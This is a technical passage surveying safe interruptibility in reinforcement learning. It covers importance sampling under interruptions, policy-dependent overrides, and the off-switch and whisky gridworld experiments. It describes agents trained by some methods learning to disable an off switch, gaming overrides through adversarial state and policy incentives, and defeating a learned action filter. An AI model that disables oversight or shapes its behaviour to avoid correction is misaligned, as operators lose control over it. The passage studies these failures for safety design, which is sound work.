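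A proof of safe interruptibility would also have to cover a base policy that changes as the agent learns. A changing policy was a problem for Sarsa(λ) even without an operator. Singh and colleagues wrote that their results did not seem to extend naturally to multi-step on-policy methods. Gordon noted in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000) that Richard Sutton had listed the convergence of Sarsa(λ) among four especially important open questions in the theory of reinforcement learning. Gordon proved that if a learner has shared parameters and changes its policy only between episodes, the parameters end up within a bounded region, where they may keep moving between the solutions for different policies.

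## Monte Carlo learning, an off-policy method that can fail

A longer target in Sarsa(λ) can contain more forced actions, and Monte Carlo methods use the longest target possible. The learner updates its estimates only after the agent finishes an *episode*, a stretch of experience with a definite end, such as one delivery or one game. For each action the agent took, the learner adds up all the reward that followed, called the *return*. The estimated Q-value of an action in a given state is the average return over all episodes that contain that action in that state.

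Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Monte Carlo Methods*, list as an advantage that each value estimate does not rely on the others. For example, the method may suffer less when the agent's state leaves out something relevant. Not relying on other estimates becomes a drawback when the agent is interrupted. Q-learning can use the highest value in its table instead of the value of a forced action, but a Monte Carlo return includes the rewards that followed, even those after forced actions. A Monte Carlo learner therefore has to either discard the interrupted episodes or correct for them.

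### Deleting interrupted episodes

Deletion can make an action look worse than it is, as in the two-room example for Sarsa(λ), but it can also make one look better. In an example that Orseau and Armstrong refer to, the agent starts with a choice between action a, worth γ/3, and action b, worth γ/2, so b is better. These outcomes would produce those values:

- Action b leads to a state where the agent earns ½.
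- Action a leads to a state from which the agent goes, with equal chance, to a good room that pays ⅔ or a bad room that pays nothing.

If the operator interrupts the agent whenever it enters the bad room, and the learner deletes those episodes, every remaining episode with action a ends in the good room, so a appears to be worth 2γ/3. That is more than the γ/2 that b is worth, so the agent switches to a, which leads to the bad room and an interruption half the time, whereas b never does. More data doesn't remove the bias. Letting some interruption requests fail doesn't remove it either, unless many of them fail. With these outcomes, the agent comes to prefer a once the operator interrupts more than two-thirds of visits to the bad room.

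Deleting single steps is safer. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it leaves a one-step learner's data unbiased if the chance of an interruption depends on the state and action but not on what the action leads to. They apply this result to agents that learn side by side without seeing each other's actions. Suppose two agents each receive a reward of 1 when they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and an operator keeps forcing the first to choose action 0 and the second to choose action 1. The first agent would learn that choosing 0 is rarely rewarded, but only because the operator keeps overriding its partner. If both agents drop every step on which the operator overrode either of them, this effect disappears.

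The same paper shows that deletion causes bias when it depends on the state the agent reaches. If the learner drops every step that leads to a certain state, that state appears unreachable. A Monte Carlo learner that deletes whole episodes usually has this problem, because whether the operator intervenes usually depends on which states the agent visited.

### Weighting episodes instead

The standard correction, *importance sampling*, keeps every episode but gives it a weight. For each action the agent took later in the episode, the learner divides the probability of that action under the base policy by its probability under the interruptible policy, then multiplies these ratios together:

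w = product of π(a | s) / INT(π)(a | s) over all later steps

An episode that is ten times as likely under the base policy as under the interruptible one gets a weight of 10. The weights correct for the effect of interruptions on how often each episode occurs, so the average weighted return equals the average return under the base policy. The learner can compute the weights without knowing how the environment works, because the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out.

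In an example environment, taking action a in s1 earns nothing and leads to s2. In s2, action a earns −1, action b earns −3, and either ends the episode. The base policy chooses between a and b at random, so taking a in s1 has a value of −2 without discounting. The operator requests an interruption on every visit to s2 and forces b, with θ fixed at 0.9.

| Action in s2 | Reward | Chance under base policy | Chance under interruptible policy | Weight |
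|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| b | −3 | 50% | 95% | 0.526 |

In 100 typical episodes, the agent takes action a 5 times and action b 95 times, so the plain average is −2.9. After weighting, each action has a total weight of 50, and the average is −2.

*Ordinary* importance sampling divides the weighted sum of returns by the number of episodes, while *weighted* importance sampling divides it by the sum of the weights. If the agent takes a in the first episode, the ordinary estimate is −10 and the weighted estimate is −1. The ordinary estimate is correct on average after any number of episodes, but it can vary enormously. The weighted estimate has a bias that fades with more data, but it usually varies much less, so Sutton and Barto strongly prefer it in practice.

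Both versions need more information than Q-learning, which needs no modification to ignore interruptions. Computing the weights requires knowing the interruption policy, the value of θ, and when the operator made a request. The agent must also have some chance of taking every action that the base policy might take, so θ must again stay below 1.

### How one episode can ruin the estimate

Safe interruptibility requires θ to rise towards 1, so the interruptible policy changes from episode to episode. Armstrong, in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, showed that importance sampling can then fail, even though the base policy stays fixed and the learner only has to estimate its value.

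The counterexample uses the environment from the table, but now, from the second episode on,

θ = 1 − 1/(n log n)

where n is the number of the episode. The agent takes a in s2 with probability 1/(2n log n). These probabilities have an infinite sum, and the episodes are independent, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent takes a infinitely often. It also takes b infinitely often. Every possible episode therefore keeps occurring, yet neither estimate settles at −2.

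The method can fail because an episode with action *a* has a weight of n log n, while each episode with action *b* has a weight of about ½. The next table shows what happens when the agent takes *a* for the first time after a long run of *b*.

| Episode in which the agent takes a | Weight of that episode | Ordinary estimate, before and after | Weighted estimate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
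| 1,000 | about 6,900 | −1.5, then −8.4 | −3, then −1.13 |
| 1,000,000 | about 13.8 million | −1.5, then −15.3 | −3, then −1.07 |

A single episode with a outweighs all the earlier episodes together. Later episodes with b gradually dilute its effect. If it was episode 1,000, both estimates pass through the correct value of −2 at about episode 14,000. The ordinary estimate then continues towards −1.5 and the weighted one towards −3, until the agent takes a again. That can take a very long time, because the chance of another such episode between episodes 1,000 and 1,000,000 is only about 30%. Armstrong proved that these jumps never die out. The ordinary estimate's jumps grow without limit, roughly in proportion to log n.

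The ordinary estimate remains correct on average, because the rare large errors balance the common small ones. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, prove more generally that in experiments with one decision per participant, the estimate stays unbiased however the probabilities change, but its variance grows with the average of 1/probability. In Armstrong's example, the variance after n episodes is about (log n)/4, so the estimate becomes less reliable as data accumulate.

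A learner that stored a separate value for each action in s2 and averaged them according to the base policy would not have this problem. It would record −1 for action a the first time the agent took it, and would have the correct value of −2 from then on.

Armstrong adds that both estimates can fail to reveal the best policy. This would not happen in s2, where no later actions follow, so all weights are 1. But suppose s1 had a second action that always earned −2.5. Taking a in s1 is worth −2, which is better, but its weighted estimate would keep moving between about −1 and −3, so the learner would change its preference infinitely often. The same would happen with the ordinary estimate, which keeps moving between −1.5 and values far below −2.5.

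### How slowly θ has to rise

Armstrong also gives a sufficient condition for both estimates to converge with probability 1. Write σ for 1/(1 − θ), which is the most that one choice can multiply an episode's weight by. The condition is that σ eventually never decreases and that, for some δ > 0 and all large n,

σ^√(log n) < n^(1 − δ)

The base policy must also have some chance of visiting every state and taking every action there, and every episode must end in finite expected time whatever the agent does. Three cases follow from this theorem:

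- A constant θ below 1 is always safe.
- θ = 1 − 1/log n rises slowly enough.
- θ can rise at any speed if the interruption policy itself keeps a fixed minimum chance of taking each action the base policy might take.

In the last case, the operator sometimes does what the agent would have done. If the interruption policy in the example took action a in state s2 10% of the time, the weight of an episode with a would be at most 5.

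The proof adapts the law of large numbers. An episode that passes through l interrupted choices can have a weight of up to σ^l, so long episodes can distort the estimate the most. But the chance of an episode lasting l steps under the base policy shrinks exponentially with l. Armstrong therefore splits the estimate at an episode length of about √(log n). Longer episodes contribute almost nothing on average, and the condition on σ makes the variance from shorter ones vanish. To extend the result to the weighted estimate, Armstrong considers the same environment with a total reward of 1 in every episode. The ordinary estimate is then the sum of the weights divided by the number of episodes. This ratio must converge to 1, so dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes makes no difference in the long run.

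The condition requires 1 − θ to shrink a little more slowly than e^(−√(log n)), which is about 2.4% after a million episodes, compared with 7.2% for 1/log n. The time-based exploration schedule from Proposition 11 meets the condition because it uses a logarithm, but the visit-based one, θ = 1 − c′/√n, does not.

The visit-based schedule can fail. Suppose c′ = 1, every episode passes through two interrupted states in a row, and the base policy always takes an action that the interruption policy never takes. The agent gets through both states undisturbed with probability 1/n, and such an episode has a weight of n. These episodes occur infinitely often, and each shifts the ordinary estimate by about the episode's whole return. The same schedule gives Q-learning enough exploration to converge.

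### Convergence that takes too long

Even with a constant θ, convergence can be too slow to be useful. Sutton and Barto give a one-state example that also works as an interruption problem. The base policy always goes left, which returns the agent to the same state nine times out of ten and otherwise ends the episode with a reward of 1. Going left is therefore worth 1. Half the time, an interruption makes the agent go right, which ends the episode with no reward.

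Each extra loop doubles an episode's weight, which quadruples the squared weight, but reduces the episode's probability only to 45% of its previous value. The average squared weight is therefore infinite, and so is the variance. In ten simulated runs, the ordinary estimate had not settled near 1 after millions of episodes. It must do so eventually, because the law of large numbers requires only a finite average. The weighted estimate is exactly 1 from the first episode that ends with a move to the left. Armstrong's calculation for a similar loop implies that even an interruption probability of 10% would make the variance infinite here.

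Statisticians have the same problem with experiments that assign fewer people to a treatment as it begins to look worse. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) reduce the influence of observations made when the treatment was very unlikely. Their theorem requires some noise in the rewards and an effective number of observations that grows without limit. If the rewards in Armstrong's counterexample were slightly noisy and the learner scaled each observation by its probability, both conditions would hold and the estimate would converge. However, the effective number of observations of *a* would be only about 1.7 after a million episodes.

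Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, construct confidence intervals that remain valid when the probabilities fall no faster than t^(−α), for any α below 1. They list earlier results for evaluating a fixed policy that required α to be at most ½. Armstrong's failures begin at α = 1, since the estimates also fail to converge for θ = 1 − 1/n. But these statistical results cover only one decision per person. In an episode with several interrupted choices, the exponents add, so two states with α = ½ were enough to cause a failure.

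### Interruptions that depend on one another

All these theorems assume that the agent makes a fresh draw in each state to decide whether an interruption takes effect. A note at the end of Armstrong's report drops this assumption, and the method then fails even with θ fixed at ½.

In each of two states, s2 and then s3, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. The base policy always takes a, so taking a in s2 is worth 2. The interruption forces b in each state half the time, but always in exactly one of the two per episode. An agent that takes a in s2 is therefore always forced to take b in s3, and it never earns 2. Because the base policy never takes b, every such episode has a weight of zero. The ordinary estimate is then 0, and the weighted estimate is undefined. (Armstrong's note gives an estimate of 1 and a true value of 3/2, but these don't follow from its definitions.)

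In each state, the agent has a 50% chance of doing what the base policy would do, but it can never do so for a whole episode, which a Monte Carlo learner needs. Q-learning would still find the value of 2, because it can combine the reward in s2 from one episode with the value of s3 from another.

Real interruptions are more likely to be linked in the opposite way, because a switched-off robot usually stays off for a while. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether the operator forces b in both states or in neither, so that half of all episodes are undisturbed. A learner that assumed independent draws would give an episode with a in s2 a weight of 2 to correct for a possible interruption in s3, even though taking a in s2 means that the operator is not interrupting that episode. Its ordinary estimate would be 4 instead of 2. The learner gets the correct weight, 1, if it compares the probabilities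 of the whole sequence of actions, as Armstrong recommends for linked choices.

With the correct weights, long interruptions are easier to handle than independent ones. If θ is 0.9 and one draw covers ten states, the agent is uninterrupted in all ten 10% of the time, and such an episode has a weight of 10. With ten independent draws, the chance is one in ten billion and the weight is ten billion. However, computing the correct weights requires knowing how the draws are linked. Orseau and Armstrong use independent draws at every step and leave scheduled interruptions, such as one hour every night at 2 a.m., to future work.

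### Evaluating a policy and improving it

Armstrong's results concern estimating the value of a fixed base policy, while safe interruptibility requires the base policy to become optimal, so the convergence theorem does not prove that Monte Carlo learning is safely interruptible. The counterexample does not prove that it is not, either, because the definition lets the designer choose a slower θ.

Improving the policy during learning adds another difficulty. In the usual off-policy version, the learner evaluates the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If an episode contains any other action, everything before it gets a weight of zero. Sutton and Barto point out that the method therefore learns only from the ends of episodes. If every warehouse episode ended with the operator forcing the robot indoors when the greedy action was to carry another box,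 the method would learn nothing from what the robot did before that.

In 2018, nobody had fully proved that a simple Monte Carlo method converges to the optimal policy, even without an operator interrupting the agent. The method begins each episode with a randomly chosen state and action and updates its policy after every episode. Sutton and Barto called its convergence one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning.

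## Policy search and overrides that depend on the policy

Every learner discussed so far stores an estimate for each action in each state. *Policy search* methods can do without these estimates. They run a whole policy, add up the reward it earns, and adjust its parameters to earn more. An *evolution strategy*, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of the current policy, runs each for some episodes, and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored best. Orseau and Armstrong wrote at the end of their paper that they were unsure whether designers could easily make such methods safely interruptible.

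In the warehouse example, when it rains half the time, the policy "always go out and carry boxes" earns about 3.1 and "stay in and sort" earns 6. An evolution strategy therefore favors staying in, although going out would earn 9 without interruptions. Safe Sarsa can replace a forced next action with a hypothetical one, but an evolution strategy uses only the total reward, which already includes the consequences of every forced action.

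### A decision process with overrides

Langlois and Everitt add one ingredient to a Markov decision process, a function

P(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its base policy is π. The actions the agent really takes then follow an *executed policy*, which may differ from the base policy in any way. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible policy is the special case in which the function mixes the base policy with a fixed interruption policy.

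The function takes the whole policy as input, so an override in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another. A supervisor might test the policy in a simulator before letting the agent act, or inspect a neural network's internal activations and let the agent proceed only if they look acceptable. The framework also covers unintended changes, such as errors from compressing a network to fit on a robot's hardware.

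In an ordinary Markov decision process, several definitions of what a learner is looking for all lead to an optimal policy, but with overrides they can lead to different policies.

### What each objective leads to

**Reward maximisation** means searching for the base policy with the highest total reward when overrides are in effect. This is the objective of evolution strategies and other methods that use only a policy's score. Under Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions, it leads to the int-optimal policy, which can fail to meet even the weak definition of safe interruptibility.

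In the two-state environment, suppose the operator always forces b in s2, and let p be the probability that the base policy takes a in s1. Starting in s1, the policy is worth

V = (0.9 + 0.1p) / (0.5 + 0.25p)

This falls steadily from 1.8 at p = 0 to 1.33 at p = 1. A search that follows the total reward therefore moves towards b, although a is optimal without interruptions. So the answer to Orseau and Armstrong's question is no for plain policy search. Langlois and Everitt do not prove that any particular evolution strategy reaches the maximum, and the one they tested can get stuck at a local optimum.

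Q-learning's objective is to solve the Bellman optimality equation. This equation contains neither the override function nor θ, so its solution is the optimal policy for the environment without overrides.

**The virtual policy value** is the objective of Safe Sarsa. It averages over the base policy's next actions, again without overrides. The base policy must also be greedy with respect to its own values. This makes it optimal, so the objective has the same solution as Bellman optimality.

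**The empirical policy value** is the objective of ordinary Sarsa, which averages over the executed policy instead:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[average of Q(s′, ·) under P(· | π, s′)]

For a fixed base policy, this is the true value of executing a now and continuing with overrides in place. But the base policy chooses the action with the highest value as though no override could replace it, so ordinary Sarsa accounts for overrides of future actions but not of the current one.

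Under Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, ignoring the present override does no harm, because the chance of an interruption in a state does not depend on what the base policy would have done there. The greedy action is therefore still the best choice when no interruption occurs, which is why ordinary Sarsa learns the int-optimal policy. Ignoring the present override and accounting for it become different objectives only when the agent's choice affects the override.

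Langlois and Everitt show this with a three-armed gambling machine whose arms pay 1, 0 and −1. Each episode lasts one step. The override favours the arms that the base policy avoids, executing each with probability proportional to e^(−3π(a)). If the base policy always picks the best arm, the agent pulls that arm only 2.4% of the time and each of the others 48.8% of the time. They ran each method 100 times:

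| Method | Probability of the arm paying 1 | Probability of the arm paying 0 | Probability of the arm paying −1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Safe Sarsa and ordinary Sarsa | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategy | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.54 |

The probabilities are those of the base policy. Ordinary Sarsa behaves like Q-learning here because a one-step episode has no future overrides. The evolution strategy gives the worst arm the highest probability, so the override pulls the best one. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, behaves differently from the other methods, for reasons discussed below.

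An agent can avoid losing reward to overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states where overrides reduce its reward less, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy so that overrides do not trigger. Langlois and Everitt call the corresponding incentives an *adversarial state incentive* and an *adversarial policy incentive*. Reward maximisation creates both, while the empirical policy value creates only the state incentive. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues as a practical example of the problem. In that experiment, an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

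The agent does not need to observe the override rule for any of this. Langlois and Everitt drew an arrow from the rule to the policy because training under a different rule can produce a different policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the diagram to show that each decision depends on the state and cannot depend on the override's outcome.

### Theorems 5 to 8

These objectives describe what learning would converge to, so Langlois and Everitt also had to show that learners that use lookup tables do converge to it. Their theorems assume bounded rewards, the usual conditions on learning rates, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often.

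- **Theorem 5** covers any learner that draws the next action in its target from some rule, which may depend on the current table. If the rule settles down and the resulting equation has a solution, then the solution is unique and the table converges to it.
- **Theorem 6** applies this to Q-learning, whose table converges to the optimal Q-values for the environment without overrides.
- **Theorem 7** gives the same result for Safe Sarsa if its base policy becomes greedy in the limit.
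- **Theorem 8** states that ordinary Sarsa converges to a solution of the empirical objective, if one exists and the base policy becomes greedy in the limit.

Theorem 5 is too broad, as the Boltzmann exploration example showed, but Theorems 6 and 7 still hold. Theorem 8 holds for Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions, because their contraction argument applies, but it needs more care when overrides depend on the policy.

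Langlois and Everitt's example of an objective with no solution has one state and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with a reward of −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state. If the base policy is certain to choose action 3, the agent executes action 2 instead.

Under a base policy that always chooses action 3, the next executed action is always 2, so action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. Action 1 is worth 2, so this policy is not greedy. Under any other policy, nothing triggers the override. Action 2 is never the greedy choice, and if the policy avoids it, action 3 is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. A greedy policy would then always choose action 3, which is the case just ruled out. (The published proof gets some of the intermediate steps wrong, but its conclusion holds.)

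A learner can still converge in this environment. During training, an ε-greedy policy never assigns probability 1 to any action, so the override never happens. Sarsa's estimate for action 3 therefore rises towards 10 as ε falls. If someone then turns exploration off, the policy becomes deterministic, the override triggers, and the agent gets −2.

With a less abrupt override, the policy itself would not settle. Suppose the override took effect 99% of the time whenever the base policy chose action 3 with probability above 90%. The estimate for action 3 would rise towards 2.8 while the agent preferred action 1 and fall towards about −0.8 while it preferred action 3. The estimate would stay close to 2, and the preferred action would keep changing.

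If the override in the original example instead replaces action 1 with action 2 whenever the base policy is certain to choose action 1, there are two consistent solutions. One is "always choose 3", because action 3 is worth 10. The other is "always choose 1", because the override then makes action 3 worth only −0.8, while the table still gives action 1 a value of 2. So the uniqueness claim can fail for ordinary Sarsa as well when overrides depend on the policy.

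### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested four methods in two grid environments from Leike and colleagues. In the off-switch environment, the agent has to pass through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. A button on a longer route disables the interruption. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. An interrupted episode therefore totals −100, and an agent that ignores the button averages less than −25. An agent that presses the button gets a positive total if its whole route takes fewer than 50 steps.

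In the original version, whether the interruption holds the agent depends on whether it held the agent earlier in the episode. Langlois and Everitt removed this dependence by adding a cell. The first interruption moves the agent into the new cell, where interruptions are permanent.

In the whisky environment, the agent can pick up a flask for a reward of 5 on its way to a goal with a reward of 50. After drinking, it mostly moves at random. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid in which random actions, biased away from the goal, replace 90% of the drunk agent's chosen actions. When the drunk agent tries to move right, it does so only 19% of the time and moves left 36% of the time.

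They report 15 training runs per method and 10⁸ steps, with these results:

| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The entries show which way the trained policy was more likely to move where the routes first divide. The paper's appendix instead gives 10 runs of 10⁷ steps, and Langlois's instructions, published with the code in *MAMDP Experiments*, also specify 10 runs.

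The off-switch result for Safe Sarsa is less stable than the table suggests. Late in training, its probability of disabling the switch rose, and individual runs moved back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt think the cause was probably their fixed learning rate of 0.1, which they chose because a rate of 1/n propagated the loss from a permanent interruption extremely slowly. A fixed learning rate violates the conditions of Theorem 7, as does their fixed ε of 0.1.

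Q-learning and Safe Sarsa leave the button alone and drink the whisky because they make the same calculation in both environments. They value each new state as though the agent will take the base policy's next action. Under that assumption, pressing the button is a detour with no benefit, and drinking the whisky gains 5 points with no downside, since a drunk agent could still walk straight to the goal. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy account for the actions the agent actually executes, so they learn how much reward it loses to interruptions and to drunkenness.

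The designers want the agent to ignore the operator but take account of the whisky, though both make the executed action differ from the chosen one. Q-learning should therefore record the executed action for the off switch, but the base policy's choice for the whisky, so that the agent learns to avoid the flask. The designer can choose which action to record only when the executed action depends only on the current state and the action chosen there, which is not the case when a supervisor bases the override on the rest of the policy.

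Leike and colleagues had to attend to the same detail when they tested Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning. Rainbow ignored the off switch only after they changed the code to record the forced move up instead of the intended move left. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly advises that when an agent has a *shield*, a module that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, the learner's value estimates should use the executed action.

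In another experiment by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act. The four methods again differed in whether and how they accounted for oversight.

### Is off-policy learning the explanation?

Leike and colleagues attributed the pattern to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Off-policy methods learn the best policy as if the agent could follow it, so they ignore interruptions and drink the whisky. On-policy methods learn to cope with the flaws of the policy they follow. In experiments consistent with this account, Rainbow left the off switch alone, while A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, learned to disable it. Rainbow stopped drinking the whisky when the researchers gave it a Sarsa update.

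Langlois and Everitt reply that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms does not predict what a learner will do. They class Safe Sarsa as on-policy, yet it learns the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy.

This dispute is partly about terminology, because Safe Sarsa is on-policy only with respect to the base policy. If "on-policy" refers to the executed policy, Leike and colleagues' rule correctly predicts both columns of the table above. They also wrote that a simple modification can sometimes make on-policy methods safely interruptible, so they already allowed for methods like Safe Sarsa.

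But the rule still cannot explain the gambling machine, where ordinary Sarsa earned −0.46 and the evolution strategy 0.55. Both learn from executed actions, but only the evolution strategy accounts for how its present choice affects the override, which is why their results differ. Overrides can also influence learners from an off-policy family. Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its targets covered three steps, so Leike and colleagues gave it one-step targets. A three-step target includes actions the agent executed, and the usual version of Rainbow does not correct for them.

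Langlois and Everitt's approach is more reliable. They write down the equation the learner satisfies in the limit and check whether the override function appears in it.

### Policy gradients when something replaces the agent's actions

Policy-gradient methods also search over policies, but they use individual actions as well as the total reward. REINFORCE, the simplest, changes the parameters in the direction

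(total reward) × ∇ log π(a | s)

added up over the steps of an episode. Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the quantity after it rises fastest. On average, this is the direction in which the policy's reward rises, provided that the base policy itself chose each action. With overrides, a may come from elsewhere, and the formula then credits or blames the base policy for actions it did not choose. On the gambling machine, REINFORCE did worse than the methods that ignored the override, and worse than choosing at random, which earns 0. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

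*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) derived the correct gradient for one common kind of override, in which a fixed recovery controller takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a region of safe postures. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms from the policy, the controller and the environment, and only the policy's terms depend on the parameters being trained. The learner can therefore drop the log π terms for steps under the controller, while keeping the rewards from those steps in the total.

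The same argument works for Orseau and Armstrong's random interruptions if the learner knows which steps an interruption took effect on, but not for a supervisor who inspects the policy, because the override then also depends on the parameters.

This correction removes the bias in REINFORCE, but the corrected algorithm is still not safely interruptible because it follows the true gradient of the reward earned with overrides in place. In the two-state environment, that gradient is the slope of V in the formula above, which leads to b. For Daneshmand and colleagues, this reward is worth maximising because they assume that the recovery controller will stay on the robot after training.

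They also bound the difference between what a policy earns with the controller and what it would earn alone:

difference ≤ 2 × (largest reward) × β / (1 − γ)²

Here β is the discounted share of time that the policy, acting alone, would spend outside the safe region. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if β is below 1%. The method enlarges the safe region during training so that the controller steps in less often, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's θ makes interruptions more reliable over time.

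The difference can be small because the agent avoids the overrides rather than ignoring them. In the two-state environment, a policy that always takes b in s1 never enters s2, so β is zero and the policy earns 1.8 with or without the operator. The bound is then zero, even though the best uninterrupted policy would earn 2.

Judged by its own goals, the method works well. In simulations of three robot bodies, with ten random seeds each, robots trained with it fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often during training than robots trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Their final reward was as good or better. Besides the corrected gradient, the method includes better value estimates near the edge of the safe region and a term that trains the policy to imitate successful recoveries.

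Importance sampling could in principle estimate the reward a policy would earn without overrides. But Daneshmand and colleagues' controller always picks a single action from a continuous range, so it has no probability density from which to compute the importance weights. Even with random controllers, the variance of the importance-weighted gradient was up to 13 orders of magnitude higher than the variance of their own gradient estimate. If some interventions failed, as some requests do in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the learner would see what the base policy does in those states, but it would still have the large weights that cause problems for Monte Carlo learners.

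Safety filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one raise a different difficulty, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If a robot's speed limit is 1, a policy that proposes 3 and one that proposes 5 both produce a speed of 1 and earn the same reward. The reward then provides no signal for changing the proposal in either direction.

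A safety filter can be treated as part of the environment or built into the policy. The optimal values are the same under mild assumptions, but aliasing, where the filter maps different proposed actions to the same executed action, harms learning more when the filter is part of the policy, because it directly removes components of the gradient. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. This deliberately trains the agent to avoid corrections, which makes sense for a filter that only blocks unsafe actions.

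Much recent work also aims to make agents learn from overrides. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method for training robots that treats the start of each human takeover as a negative reward. In Pronovost and colleagues' simulation, RLIF taught a landing craft to stay away from the ground. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) applies overrides to language-model agents by correcting some of their responses during training, which turns many failed attempts into successes. The agents increasingly succeeded without corrections, and the remaining corrections grew closer to what the agents would have produced anyway. Such training succeeds when corrections permanently change the policy, the effect that safe interruptibility is meant to prevent.

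A policy-gradient learner can be made to ignore interruptions if, instead of the total reward, it uses action values (Q-values) from a table trained with the Safe Sarsa update. If its policy also becomes greedy with respect to that table and exploration continues, Theorem 7 applies. An evolution strategy has no such table, so the designer has to remove the effect of interruptions from the score. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal by Riedl and Harrison (2017) to continue an interrupted episode in simulation. The score would then reflect what the policy could have earned without the interruption, to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

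## An agent for all computable deterministic environments

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require a finite number of states, each of which the agent visits repeatedly. Many tasks do not meet these conditions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of a chatbot. The person talking to it never returns to an earlier state, so in a table with one row per state, no row would be visited twice.

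Orseau and Armstrong therefore asked whether safe interruptibility is possible in a much larger class of environments. This class includes every deterministic program that takes the actions so far and returns the next observation and reward. Such a program can have unlimited memory, change its rules at step one billion, or contain traps that no agent can escape.

### AIXI and its prior

The best-known agent for such environments is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior that assigns a probability to every computable environment, including random ones. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment roughly halves that environment's probability. AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it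 as a theoretical upper limit, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes it as one.

AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior, which depends on the programming language used to measure program length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much harm a bad choice of language can do. The construction starts with any computable policy and adds a heavily weighted environment to the mixture. This environment behaves like the rest of the mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An agent that never deviates gets no evidence against this environment, so the environment's weight never falls.

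With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a prior can weight environments so that any deviation from a given policy seems worth less than 0.1 to AIXI. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 0.1. A warehouse robot with such a prior could sort boxes for a reward of 0.6 per step and never find out what happens outside.

Less contrived priors also cause problems, because a Bayesian agent may decide that exploring would lower its expected reward. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other either switches permanently from 0 to 1 at an unknown step or stays at 0 forever, and the prior gives each possibility a probability of ½. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, however, the probability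 that it stays at 0 forever is 102/103, and another try has an expected value of at most about 0.455. The agent then takes the first action forever, even if the second starts giving 1 at step 200.

Orseau had already proved that AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, so it cannot meet the definition of safe interruptibility there, even if nobody interrupts it. Forced actions do not cause this failure, because AIXI, like Q-learning, learns the results of each action, regardless of who chose it.

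### The first model that fits

Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that does explore enough. It has a list of all deterministic computable environments, in any order, and acts as if the first one that agrees with its entire history were the true one. If an observation contradicts that model, the agent moves down the list and never comes back to it. The true environment is on the list and no observation can contradict it, so the agent changes models only finitely many times.

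The model the agent settles on may still be wrong, because a false model can fit everything the agent has seen but mispredict the results of actions it has not tried. The agent therefore explores at random. At each step t, it has probability 1/t of starting an exploration phase that lasts log t steps.

Exploring with single random moves would not be enough. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0, except that after three downs in a row every further down gives 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, going up forever has a discounted return of 5 and going down forever has 7.29, but an agent that tries only isolated downs always sees a reward of 0 for them. Another environment might require 30 downs in a row, or 3,000, so the exploration bursts have to keep getting longer.

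The agent is uncomputable for two reasons. First, no program can list exactly the computable environments, so no program can find the first one that fits. Second, any computable deterministic agent fails in some environment of the class. That environment runs a copy of the agent's program to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 1 for any other action and 0 for the predicted one, so the agent never gets a reward while the optimal policy gets 1 at every step. A computer with a source of random numbers could run the agent for smaller classes that a program can list, such as finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

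### Two changes for an interrupted agent

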